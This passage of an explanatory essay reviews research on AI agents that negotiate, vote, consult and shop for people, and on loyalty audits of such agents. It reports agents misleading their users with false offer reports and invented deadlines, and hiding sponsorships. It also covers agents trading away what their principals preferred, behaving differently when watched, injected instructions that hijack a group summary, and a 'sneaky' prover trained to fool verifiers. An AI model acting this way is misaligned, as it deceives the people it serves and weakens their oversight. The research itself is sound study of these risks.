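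The two results conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic sorted people's wishes into aggressive and not aggressive, whereas the car buyers and sellers wrote whole strategies and could practise with them. Anthropic's estimate for aggressive buyers is also imprecise enough to be consistent with a saving of about $3 an item, which is as much as buyers saved by using the stronger model. And in a negotiation over price alone, a better model on both sides may leave the price where it was, because one agent's skill cancels the other's. The weaker model did badly against the stronger one in Project Deal, where buyers with the weaker model paid sellers with the stronger one $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when both sides had the stronger model, although the two groups of deals covered different items.

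Simulations also suggest that bargaining between unequally skilled agents is risky. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had pairs of AI agents buy and sell real consumer products on behalf of imagined customers and shops. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an account by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the agents differed enormously in negotiating skill and quotes the researchers calling such bargaining "an inherently imbalanced game".

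In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up to Project Deal with many more repetitions, employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Anthropic reran each office's market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. However, Anthropic varied the instructions itself, so the experiment provides less evidence about how much clients differ in their skill at writing them.

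Project Swap also measured how well the agents knew their principals. Each person ranked ten books, and her agent ranked the same ten from what it had learned in the chat. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of the pairs of books, or about 27 out of 45, while random guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The error is still large, and it is the kind covered by Liang's theorem, which shows that a bigger pool of options can't make up for inaccurate copies of people. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and less because of how they traded. The same problem arose in Project Deal, where one agent correctly worked out that its principal would like a particular snowboard and bought it for him, though he already owned the same one.

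Unlike the agents in tests of disloyalty, none of these agents had instructions to serve anyone except its principal, yet some put other people first. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Financial Times report, agents told to be tough did slightly better in the book market. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. The account also says that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers balance a client's interests against a fair result, and is considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation. An employee might be glad that her agent was generous to her colleagues, but if she saw only the book it brought back, she wouldn't know that it had given up one she preferred.

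## Trials in which AI agents speak for people in group decisions

If an agent trades away the wrong book, only the person it represents loses, but its mistakes in a vote or public consultation also affect everyone else subject to the result.

In 2018 César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed giving every citizen a *digital twin*, software that predicts how they would vote on each bill before the legislature. In *Augmented Democracy*, he describes a system in which citizens would volunteer information such as survey answers or reading habits, choose a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, and correct their twin when it predicted wrongly. The twins' votes would be unofficial, but they would show how much support a bill would have if citizens decided on it themselves.

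Hidalgo proposed involving software because a lack of attention limits people's participation more than a lack of ways to vote. Madrid let its residents vote online on how to spend about €30 million, yet only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean site that puts senate bills to the public gets a few thousand votes per bill. Downs's account of rational ignorance predicts such low participation. Hidalgo thought the technology was not ready, but language models have since made the idea possible to test.

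### Predicting views that a person has not given

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data from a website where 267 people chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained six language models on data from half of these people, then had the models predict the other half's choices from details such as age, sex, education and political orientation. The models were right about 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

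The models were usually also more accurate than assuming that left-wing people always pick Lula's policies and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. But they had no data on any choices by the people they were tested on, so two citizens with the same details would have had the same twin. The models were more accurate for liberals and for people with a college education.

More recent agents know far more about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study whose latest version dates from November 2026, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances:

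| Basis of the prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about herself | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Her answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview and the other answers | 72.8% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic details were hardly more accurate than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that assumption's accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers. Much shorter interviews might do nearly as well, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of the transcript.

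The gain did not extend to games played for real money, where no version of the agent predicted people's choices better than the assumption that everyone behaves like the average player. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act when something is at stake.

### Errors that point the same way

Agents that are right 73% of the time can still produce the right result in a large vote if their errors largely cancel out, but may not if the errors favour one side. Suppose 55% of citizens favour a bill and 73% of all citizens' agents vote as the citizens would. If supporters' and opponents' agents are wrong equally often, the bill gets about 52% and passes. If only supporters' agents make errors, it gets 28% and fails.

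Some evidence suggests that errors lean one way. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, recreated a 2017 South Korean exercise in which a panel of citizens studied and debated whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from panel survey records, giving each one a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. In the real panel, 57.0% of those who took a side wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after studying the materials, and 59.2% after three days of discussion. The agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After three rounds of debate, most agents favoured stopping construction under all six models.

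The debate itself had little to do with this. When Jang and colleagues had the agents speak without seeing what anyone else said, they still ended up with similar positions. The agents were also less likely to change sides when an argument came from a fellow participant than when the same argument had no stated source. The comparison with the real panel somewhat disadvantages the agents, which read short summaries while the panel heard experts and questioned them. The agents were also given only five facts about each person, and the Brazilian and American results suggest that such facts reveal little.

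Poorly informed agents also make people seem more alike than they are. In Korean survey data, two people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices on a policy question 4% to 8% of the time, while two simulated people did so 46% to 47% of the time. Getting the totals for each answer right would not necessarily solve this. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared whole sets of 100 answers and found that six models left some real people without a close simulated counterpart. In the main tests, the models did worse than a program that drew each answer separately from the real totals, ignoring how one person's views fit together.

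When an agent lacks information about a person, it partly falls back on the model's default answers. Park and colleagues found that an agent given only demographic details agreed with the person 61% of the time and with an agent that knew nothing about her 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, the agent agreed with her 73% of the time and with the uninformed agent 64% of the time, but the agents' answers were still less varied than people's.

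A model's recommendations may be slanted even when it is given someone's policy views. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Google's Gemini the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 respondents to a German election study and asked which party each should support. Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, much more often than a benchmark based on an expert model did. It hardly ever recommended Die Linke, a left-wing party, or the BSW, which split from Die Linke. The benchmark doesn't record what voters really needed, so the results show more about how the two methods differ than about which was wrong.

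### Agents arguing over a budget

Predicting a person's choice is enough for a yes-or-no vote, but many group decisions involve discussion first. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents that each interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf in a group of five. After each round, a separate AI system redrafts the group's policy.

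In the first 1,000 discussions, the agents represented people simulated by a language model and wrote rules for how large groups of AI agents should behave. They agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some kind of action. The simulated people rated their own group's policy 4.65 out of 5 and other groups' policies 3.97.

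To force disagreement, the researchers switched to a task in which the group divided a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and payment for personal data. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how much the final budget overlapped with the one its principal wanted. If a principal wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group chose 25% for each, the overlap would be 80% of the budget (25 + 25 + 20 + 10).

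In 5,947 of these discussions, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and underlying model. Agents had more influence when their instructions called for longer messages or less cooperation, when they stated the preferred budget in numbers, and when they spoke later. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them accurately. Telling agents to argue more logically or more emotionally made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least.

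A parallel run of 6,000 discussions, in which every agent used a version of Gemini, indicates the size of these effects:

| Comparison | Gain in overlap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Own group's budget rather than another group's | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words rather than 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instructions rather than most | 3.1 |
| Stating the preferred budget in numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth rather than first | 1.8 |
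| Strongest Gemini model rather than weakest | 1.3 |

The figures for message length and cooperation extend the estimated average effects across the full range of instructions. The first row shows roughly how much a person gains by being represented at all, and a talkative agent's advantage over a terse one is more than half that gain. Someone who didn't know this could lose much of the benefit of representation even if her agent misstated none of her views. The exact effect sizes may depend on the Gemini model that drafted the policy, which was the same throughout.

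If everyone gave their agents the same instructions, much of the advantage would presumably disappear and the discussions would get longer and less friendly. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they haven't tested this.

Some participants might go further and try to hijack the system that writes the group's conclusion. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* by adding instructions for the model to one participant's opinion, using data from a British experiment on group discussion. In 57.9% of cases with one small model, this changed the summary's position (agreement, disagreement or neither). Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable. A set of defences cut the rate to 20.2%, but also changed about 15% of summaries when there was no attack.

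### How people rated being represented

Anthis and colleagues then ran a study with 746 Americans. Each person helped set budgets in three ways, in random order and on randomly chosen topics. In one, they joined the discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget without any discussion.

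Most people preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave direct participation 7.6 on average, representation by an agent 6.9, and the single AI system 6.1. The study's main claim is that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the satisfaction questionnaire that people completed after each process, and the study's other two measures of satisfaction give lower shares:

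| Measure | Agent's advantage over the single AI system | Direct participation's advantage over it | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Perceived fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The advantages are measured in standard deviations, and the last two shares were calculated from them by the same division. "Direct participation" was also unusual here, because the other four members of the group were AI agents playing invented people, and some participants found it hard to keep up with them. Nobody in the study had experienced a discussion among humans, and when the researchers asked people to compare one with having an agent, opinion split evenly.

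Participants' satisfaction does not show that their agents represented them faithfully. Participants generally said that their agents had represented them accurately, but those judgments explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between speaking for themselves and being represented. Some people evidently wanted to take part for its own sake, and one complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Participants whose agents had less cooperative instructions liked being represented more than others did, perhaps because they preferred a forceful advocate.

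To test whether an agent was faithful in Jarrett and colleagues' sense, the researchers would have had to run the same discussion twice, once with the participant and once with her agent, and see whether the result was the same. In this study the topic usually changed between the two discussions, so their results could not be compared. A pleasant agent that gave away too much could have scored well, as the weaker agents in Anthropic's market did with their clients.

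### Habermolt and its absent users

Participants in the budget study knew that a discussion was under way. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, Habermolt, where an agent can join debates that its user has never heard of. By May 2026 the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates.

A user first chats with her agent, which saves what it considers important in a free-text memory. The agent looks through the open debates at intervals she chooses and joins those on which it judges that it has enough information about her. It writes a short opinion in her name and may propose a statement that the whole group could accept. Every agent then ranks all the proposed statements. The site picks the winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule under which any statement that beats every other one head to head wins. Debates have no fixed end, so the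 winner can change whenever somebody joins or edits a contribution.

Users can also ask their agents to join a particular debate, in which case the agent first interviews them about the topic. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

| How the agent wrote the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory alone | 0.745 | 766 |
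| From memory, by agents that users ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had substantial memories of their users, and the opinions of agents with longer memories were slightly more like the others. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as alike, so the sameness probably doesn't come from one company's model.

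Only 33 opinions were based on a fresh interview, and users had chosen those debates themselves. People may have more unusual views on subjects they care about. Even so, the most likely explanation is that an agent's long record of someone's opinions may contain nothing about her view of the question at hand, so the agent writes what the model would have written anyway. The site instructed agents to say when they had no clear signal, but this evidently did not prevent the problem.

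Low and colleagues also compared the winning statements with statements written in nine other ways. AI judges found Habermolt's statements the most representative, but rated them only about 2 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored over 3, but fewer participants would recognise its statements as their own view. The judges relied on the agents' stored profiles, so they couldn't detect a profile that misrepresented its user.

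Users are supposed to catch that kind of error. Each week, another AI system scores an agent's recent actions for the risk that they misrepresent the user, and the site emails the user a link to the riskiest one. The user can edit the opinion, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it. But the scoring system also compares each action with the stored memory, so it is likely to miss a mistake already in the memory.

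Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with the opinions or may never have read them. The few corrections that came with an explanation suggest what agents get wrong. Some users toned down claims that were stronger than their own views, for example by changing "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others added a consideration the agent had left out, and one wanted simpler language. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, but gave up after the agent's rewrite conceded the point and still argued for world government.

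A correction usually updates the agent's memory, which affects what it writes in future but not similar opinions it has already submitted elsewhere. The more active an agent has been, the more work its user has to do to correct those opinions.

### More voices or fewer occasions to think

The best argument for these agents is that using an imperfect one may be better than not taking part at all. Most citizens will never read most bills, and the human representatives who read them on their behalf often misjudge what their constituents want. Anthis and colleagues add that an agent could take part in technical discussions that the person it represents would need training to follow, or see confidential material that a company or government would not show the public.

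But that holds only if the agent contributes information about the person it represents. If thousands of agents fill gaps in their information with the same model's opinion, a consultation gets more contributions but no more views, and its size makes the result look better supported than it is. Low and colleagues warn that such a process could appear to have broad participation while distorting the outcome, and that the people affected might not notice. A small survey of people who answered for themselves would then be more informative. Gudiño-Rosero adds that it matters whom the agents represent accurately, because accuracy can improve on average without improving for some groups.

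People represented by agents may also miss the occasion to form an opinion. Gudiño-Rosero calls this "political deskilling", in which citizens who trust their twins to vote correctly may stop trying to understand what the votes are about. In the budget study, people's preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points after they took part directly and by 13.9 after an agent represented them. The difference is statistically significant but small, perhaps because the agent's interview had already made people think. Some of the shift in both cases could also be ordinary inconsistency. On Habermolt, an agent working from memory doesn't interview its user, who may therefore not think about the question at all.

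This objection is stronger when an agent replaces a vote a person would have cast or a meeting she would have attended than when it handles a decision she would have ignored, since she would not have thought about that decision anyway. Hidalgo's original proposal avoids most of the danger by keeping the twins' votes unofficial and using them to start a debate. But it also relies on people to correct their twins, which Habermolt's users rarely did.

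A short interview before each important decision would partly address both problems, because the agent would have something specific to say and the person would have a reason to consider the question. It would also take up some of the attention the agent was meant to save. For questions that don't justify an interview, Gudiño-Rosero suggests modelling elected representatives from their public records instead of building a political profile of every citizen, which a future government could use to monitor or manipulate people. Citizens would again rely on politicians' views, but they could at least examine the records behind the model.

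## Audits of AI agents for loyalty and legibility

People were often satisfied with agents that had served them badly, so an auditor can't judge an agent's loyalty just by asking its user. Instead, the auditor changes one fact about the user or the setting, keeps everything else the same, and compares what the agent does. The Athens taxi study used this method, sending undercover passengers who differed only in what they seemed to know.

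This method suits AI agents even better than taxi drivers, because an auditor can repeat a request hundreds of times and no run affects the next. If an agent recommends a $300 flight to one user and a $250 flight to another, the difference may be due to chance, but an average difference of $50 over several hundred runs probably isn't.

A difference in treatment isn't always disloyal. An agent that books hotels should treat a wheelchair user differently from a marathon runner. The auditor therefore has to vary something that shouldn't affect the agent's behavior, or give an instruction that makes clear what a loyal agent would do.

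### Dearer recommendations for richer users

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal agents recommend more expensive options to users who seem rich. They invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of these five traits had two possible values, such as wealthy or in financial trouble, and the 32 users covered every combination. Half of the wealthy users therefore had junior jobs, and half of those in financial trouble were executives.

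The users made requests that gave no hint of their wealth, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The agent recommended five options from a list of 200 with fixed prices. The lists covered flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans and doctoral programmes in computer science. Depending on the test, the agent could look up the user's details, read the user's emails, or do neither. The researchers ran about 325,000 trials across 13 models.

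The table gives the average price recommended to wealthy users minus the average recommended to users in financial trouble, for seven of the models when they could look up every detail:

| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programme, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Too few valid results |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
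| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

The two models with the smallest gaps for flights had small gaps for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials. GPT-5-nano looked them up but made little use of them, so an agent can have information showing that its user is rich without acting on it.

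Most of the price gap came from agents recommending more expensive options to wealthy users. Compared with recommendations made without any information about the user, flights were $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for those in financial trouble. Insurance was $172 more expensive for wealthy users and only $14 cheaper for those in financial trouble.

Priyanshu and colleagues call this "adversarial delegation", but they accept that rich travellers may prefer a better seat. A human assistant might book one for a rich employer without being asked. Requests for the cheapest option are a clearer test. When users asked for it, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to users in financial trouble, although the list included a flight for $91. An obedient agent would recommend the same five flights to everybody, though their average price would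 also be above $91.

With the same request, the gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus had the largest overall gap, so it seems to have used the user's wealth mainly to guess unstated preferences. Ranking agents by overall gap would make Opus look less loyal than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ignored a direct request either much more often or to a much greater degree.

When wealthy users asked for the cheapest flight, agents rarely disclosed that they had weighed anything besides price. Giving a maximum price worked better than asking for the "cheapest" flight. When the maximum was set so that a quarter of the options were below it, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A price limit leaves the agent less discretion, as the mayor's spending cap did, and the user can easily check whether the agent kept to it.

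### Hiding information from the agent

A user might instead try to keep her agent from learning that she is rich. When the emails were the agents' only source of information, the gap for flights was about a third as large on average. But letting an agent read less didn't always shrink the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could read the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a larger gap when it could open only two emails, and it opened the two about money first in 97% of those trials. Agents that saw only the subject lines showed no significant gap.

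Blocking the user's financial details cut the gap for flights to less than about $20 in the capable models. Blocking other details, such as the user's job, usually left the gap unchanged or widened it. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that hiding particular facts isn't enough, because agents can work out a user's wealth from what remains.

That is plausible, but this experiment couldn't show it by blocking facts. Among the 32 invented users, executives were as likely to be in financial trouble as anyone else, so job title didn't indicate wealth, and an agent that couldn't see a user's finances had almost nothing to infer them from. Real executives are usually richer than junior staff, so hiding bank statements would probably protect real users less than it protected the invented ones.

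The users, their emails and the lists were all invented, and each trial was a single exchange. The users were also either clearly rich or clearly in trouble, which may have made the gaps larger than they would be among ordinary people.

### Agents with a sponsor

Nobody had told those agents to favour expensive options. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents for a flight-booking site, with a system prompt that encouraged but did not order them to favour certain airlines that paid the site a commission. The agent could recommend a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. The travellers were again invented. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Individual rates included 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

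Hiding the sponsorship is harder to excuse than favouring the sponsor, which could be defended as the agents doing their job, like a salesperson who recommends what the shop wants to sell. In a further test, the traveller asked to book a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor, and some agents brought up a sponsored flight anyway. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89% of such cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 98%. The model that favoured the sponsor least often in the first test was among the worst at disclosure. Wu and colleagues point out that American regulators consider it deceptive to present a ranking as objective when payments affect it.

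Wealth mattered here too. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of well-off travellers and 49% of poorer ones. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on 12 models and varied both the traveller's wealth and the site's commission. These are the rates at which GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, recommended the sponsored flight:

| Site's commission | Traveller has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
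|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The size of the commission hardly changed how often the agent recommended sponsored flights. An agent trying to make money for the site would have recommended them more often when the commission was higher. This agent behaved as if the system prompt allowed it to recommend the expensive flight to anyone who could afford it.

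Poor users weren't always safer. In another test, the system prompt told the agent to promote its sponsors, which were payday lenders, and the user said they were in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and ten open-weight models did so in 96%. The newer GPT-5.1 did so 71% of the time in Wu and colleagues' tests. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against such a loan would also count. They checked 30 replies, a small sample, and judged that this rarely happened.

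The exact rates in such audits are less reliable than they look because they depend on how the replies are classified. Agents reply in ordinary sentences, so researchers usually use another language model, the *judge*, to classify which flight each reply recommends. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges, which classified 47%, 65% and 71% of them as recommending the sponsored flight. In an early attempt, the rate was 4.7% because the judge used up its word allowance on reasoning before giving a verdict. Comparisons that use the same judge throughout are more reliable. For instance, the measured effect of users' requests hardly changed from one judge to another.

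### Interests and values that the developer builds in

A sponsor's instructions are written down somewhere, but a company's interests can also shape how it designs an agent. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, illustrates this with Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent introduced in 2025 that buys goods from other shops without the customer leaving Amazon's app. The customer gets more choice, while Amazon keeps her in the app and can record what she buys from its competitors. In 2026 Amazon made "Buy for Me" part of a broader shopping agent that draws on her purchase history. Customers don't learn how this agent weighs Amazon's products against others.

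The brief identifies a reason for Amazon to steer customers but doesn't show that Amazon does. An audit could test for steering by offering the agent two identical products and switching which one Amazon sells.

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that telling customers about the conflict of interest wouldn't be enough. A customer who knows that a company earns commissions still can't see which options the agent passed over, or whether a commission affected a particular purchase. They propose that companies that develop or deploy agents should owe users a legal duty of loyalty, beginning in fields such as health care and finance. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users towards their own products against the users' interests, and get users' consent before using their data for anything except the task or taking some high-stakes actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues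 admit that private lawsuits alone couldn't enforce this duty, because each user loses little and doesn't notice. Audits could help enforce it by finding steering that users miss.

Training can also give an agent values that its user doesn't share. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studied what this means for organisations that use AI advisers. In one of his 20 scenarios, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. The firm can keep producing and monitor the levels, or stop production and find the source. Park asked four models for advice 50 times in neutral terms, and then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: from shareholders, from competitors, and from a financial crisis. He counted how often the pressure turned a majority for the cautious or ethical option into a majority for the other one:

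| Model | Scenarios with an initial majority for the cautious or ethical option | Cases where pressure reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

In *alignment training*, a developer teaches a model to be, for example, safe and honest. The two versions of Llama are otherwise the same, so the difference between them comes from training after the initial stage.

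Park describes an adviser's possible recommendations as those within a limited distance of its default. If the adviser picks its preferred option with probability *p*, the distance it must move to reach an even split is

½ ln[1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))].

This is 0.02 when *p* is 60%, 0.51 when it is 90%, and 1.61 when it is 99%. The untrained Llama's high reversal rate is therefore less impressive than it seems, because it partly reflects weak preferences. In the ten scenarios where the model leaned towards the cautious or ethical option, it chose that option only 58% of the time on average, so a slight push was enough to reverse the preference.

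Alignment training also changed whose interests Llama ranked first. Park had it rank five groups in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before the training, it ranked shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. Afterwards, it ranked shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time. Neither ranking was neutral, so a firm using either version would get advice based on priorities the firm hadn't chosen.

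Park's experiment doesn't establish his claim that better prompts can't solve this problem, because he kept the prompts deliberately simple. In the crisis version, he told the adviser only that the company would probably go bankrupt within months unless it saved money. A firm that explained its policy and its reasons at length might have got different advice. An adviser that won't change its advice also doesn't always serve a firm badly. If the contamination is rising, the firm's customers, and perhaps later its owners, may be glad that the adviser kept recommending a halt to production.

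The developer's control over these limits is the more lasting problem. An AI adviser's limits may change when the developer next updates it, whereas an engineer who tells a firm what she would refuse to approve will probably give the same answer next month. Park suggests testing an adviser before buying it, and again after every update, on the kinds of decision it will face.

### What changes when the user is present

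Most tests of negotiating agents give the agent a description of its user and leave it to work alone, though real users often check in on their agents. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what difference this makes, using eight models and seven bargaining games, such as selling a bicycle or dividing camping supplies. It compared 5,600 negotiations without a user present to 5,600 in which one side had a user present. The user, played by the language model GPT-5.6 Terra, could talk privately with its agent and had to approve the final deal, but couldn't see the agents' messages to each other.

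Having a user raised an agent's payout by 13.7% on average. Agents with a user made 5.0 offers instead of 2.9, and conceded less at a time. The gains came mostly from games about a single price or sum. Payouts did not rise significantly in the two games about dividing several kinds of item, where players do best by finding out what each values most.

Agents with a user also misled people more. Pan and colleagues used a judge model to look for false or misleading statements and similar misconduct, and ran two further versions in which the user took less part:

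| User's part in the negotiation | Change in payout | Agents that misled or pressured their own user | Agents that misbehaved towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | Not possible | 2.6% |
| Says only things like "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Talks at the start, then leaves it to the agent | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

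The 14.3% average can't be compared with a rate for agents without users, because those agents have nobody to mislead or pressure. The rate varied widely between models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 misleading or pressuring its user in half of the games and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Without Haiku, the average would be about 9%. The judge was another GPT-5.6 model, and the two GPT agents had the lowest rates, so repeating the test with a different company's judge would be useful.

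The rise from 2.6% to 5.5% is better evidence that a user's presence changes behaviour. Longer negotiations explain only about a third of it. But the agents without a user started with a full description of what the user wanted, while the others had to find out by asking, and that extra task may explain some of the difference.

Most of the misconduct towards users consisted of false reports. In one game, an agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another told its user that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Agents also overstated their users' demands to the other side. One user set "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent called it "non-negotiable".

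None of this earned the users more. The correlation between an agent's misconduct and its payout was close to zero, so a user who judged her agent by results couldn't have told whether it had misled her. Her right to approve the deal was also a weak safeguard, because she relied on the agent's account of it. To catch the false report of $52, she would have needed to see the messages between the agents.

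### Reasons that agents give

An agent's report may describe its actions accurately and still give the wrong reason for them. A language model generates an explanation in the same way as the rest of its reply, by producing text that fits what came before. This process doesn't have to identify what led to the agent's choice, so the explanation can be false even if nothing in the agent's training or instructions encourages deception.

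An auditor can test an agent's stated reason by changing one fact at a time. In one of Priyanshu and colleagues' trials, an agent with access to a user's data found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket. Without the data, the agent recommended a $91 economy ticket for the same trip. Suppose the agent had explained that business class would let the user arrive rested. That would be true with or without the emails, so it wouldn't explain why the recommendation changed. The explanation would have left out the user's wealth, which made the difference.

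A user could run a rough version of this test by repeating her request without giving the agent access to her inbox. She would need to do this several times, since a single different response might be due to chance. She would also need to suspect already that the inbox was influencing the agent.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which sometimes reveals a consideration that the answer omits. Another AI system often monitors an agent by reading this reasoning and reviewing the agent's actions. But according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

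### Explanations that persuade and explanations that can be checked

When a principal can check an answer, as with a formal proof, she needs an explanation that makes mistakes easier to find, rather than the agent's real reasons. A convincing explanation may not make them easier to find.

Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 recommendations are good. If fluent explanations lead a user to accept 95% of both the good and the bad ones, she accepts 76 good recommendations and 19 bad ones. She trusts the agent more than before, but only 80% of what she accepts is good, the same as if she had picked at random. If the explanations instead help her spot most of the mistakes, she might accept the same 76 good recommendations and only 4 bad ones, so that 95% of what she accepts is good. Asking users how convincing they find the explanations can't distinguish these cases, so a tester has to include bad recommendations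 and see whether users reject them.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used grade-school mathematics problems to train a model to give answers that are easier to check. They repeated three steps. They first trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model as a "helpful" prover, rewarding it for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and as a "sneaky" prover, rewarding it for incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier. The next verifier learned from the sneaky solutions that the previous one had missed, which made it harder to fool.

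People with limited time then checked the solutions. As the provers' training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately, even though only a small model had served as the checker in training. The same procedure therefore produced explanations that either helped people check or misled them, depending on which answers it rewarded.

The trainers had to know the right answers to reward only correct solutions. This is easy in school mathematics but much harder for a recommendation about surgery or insurance. Rewarding whatever satisfies the checker in those cases could train an agent to be persuasive rather than correct.

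Tests on sponsored agents in 2026 tried a simpler approach, which needs no training. Maier and colleagues added one short instruction to the traveller's request and measured how often the agent still recommended the sponsored flight:

| Instruction added by the user | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
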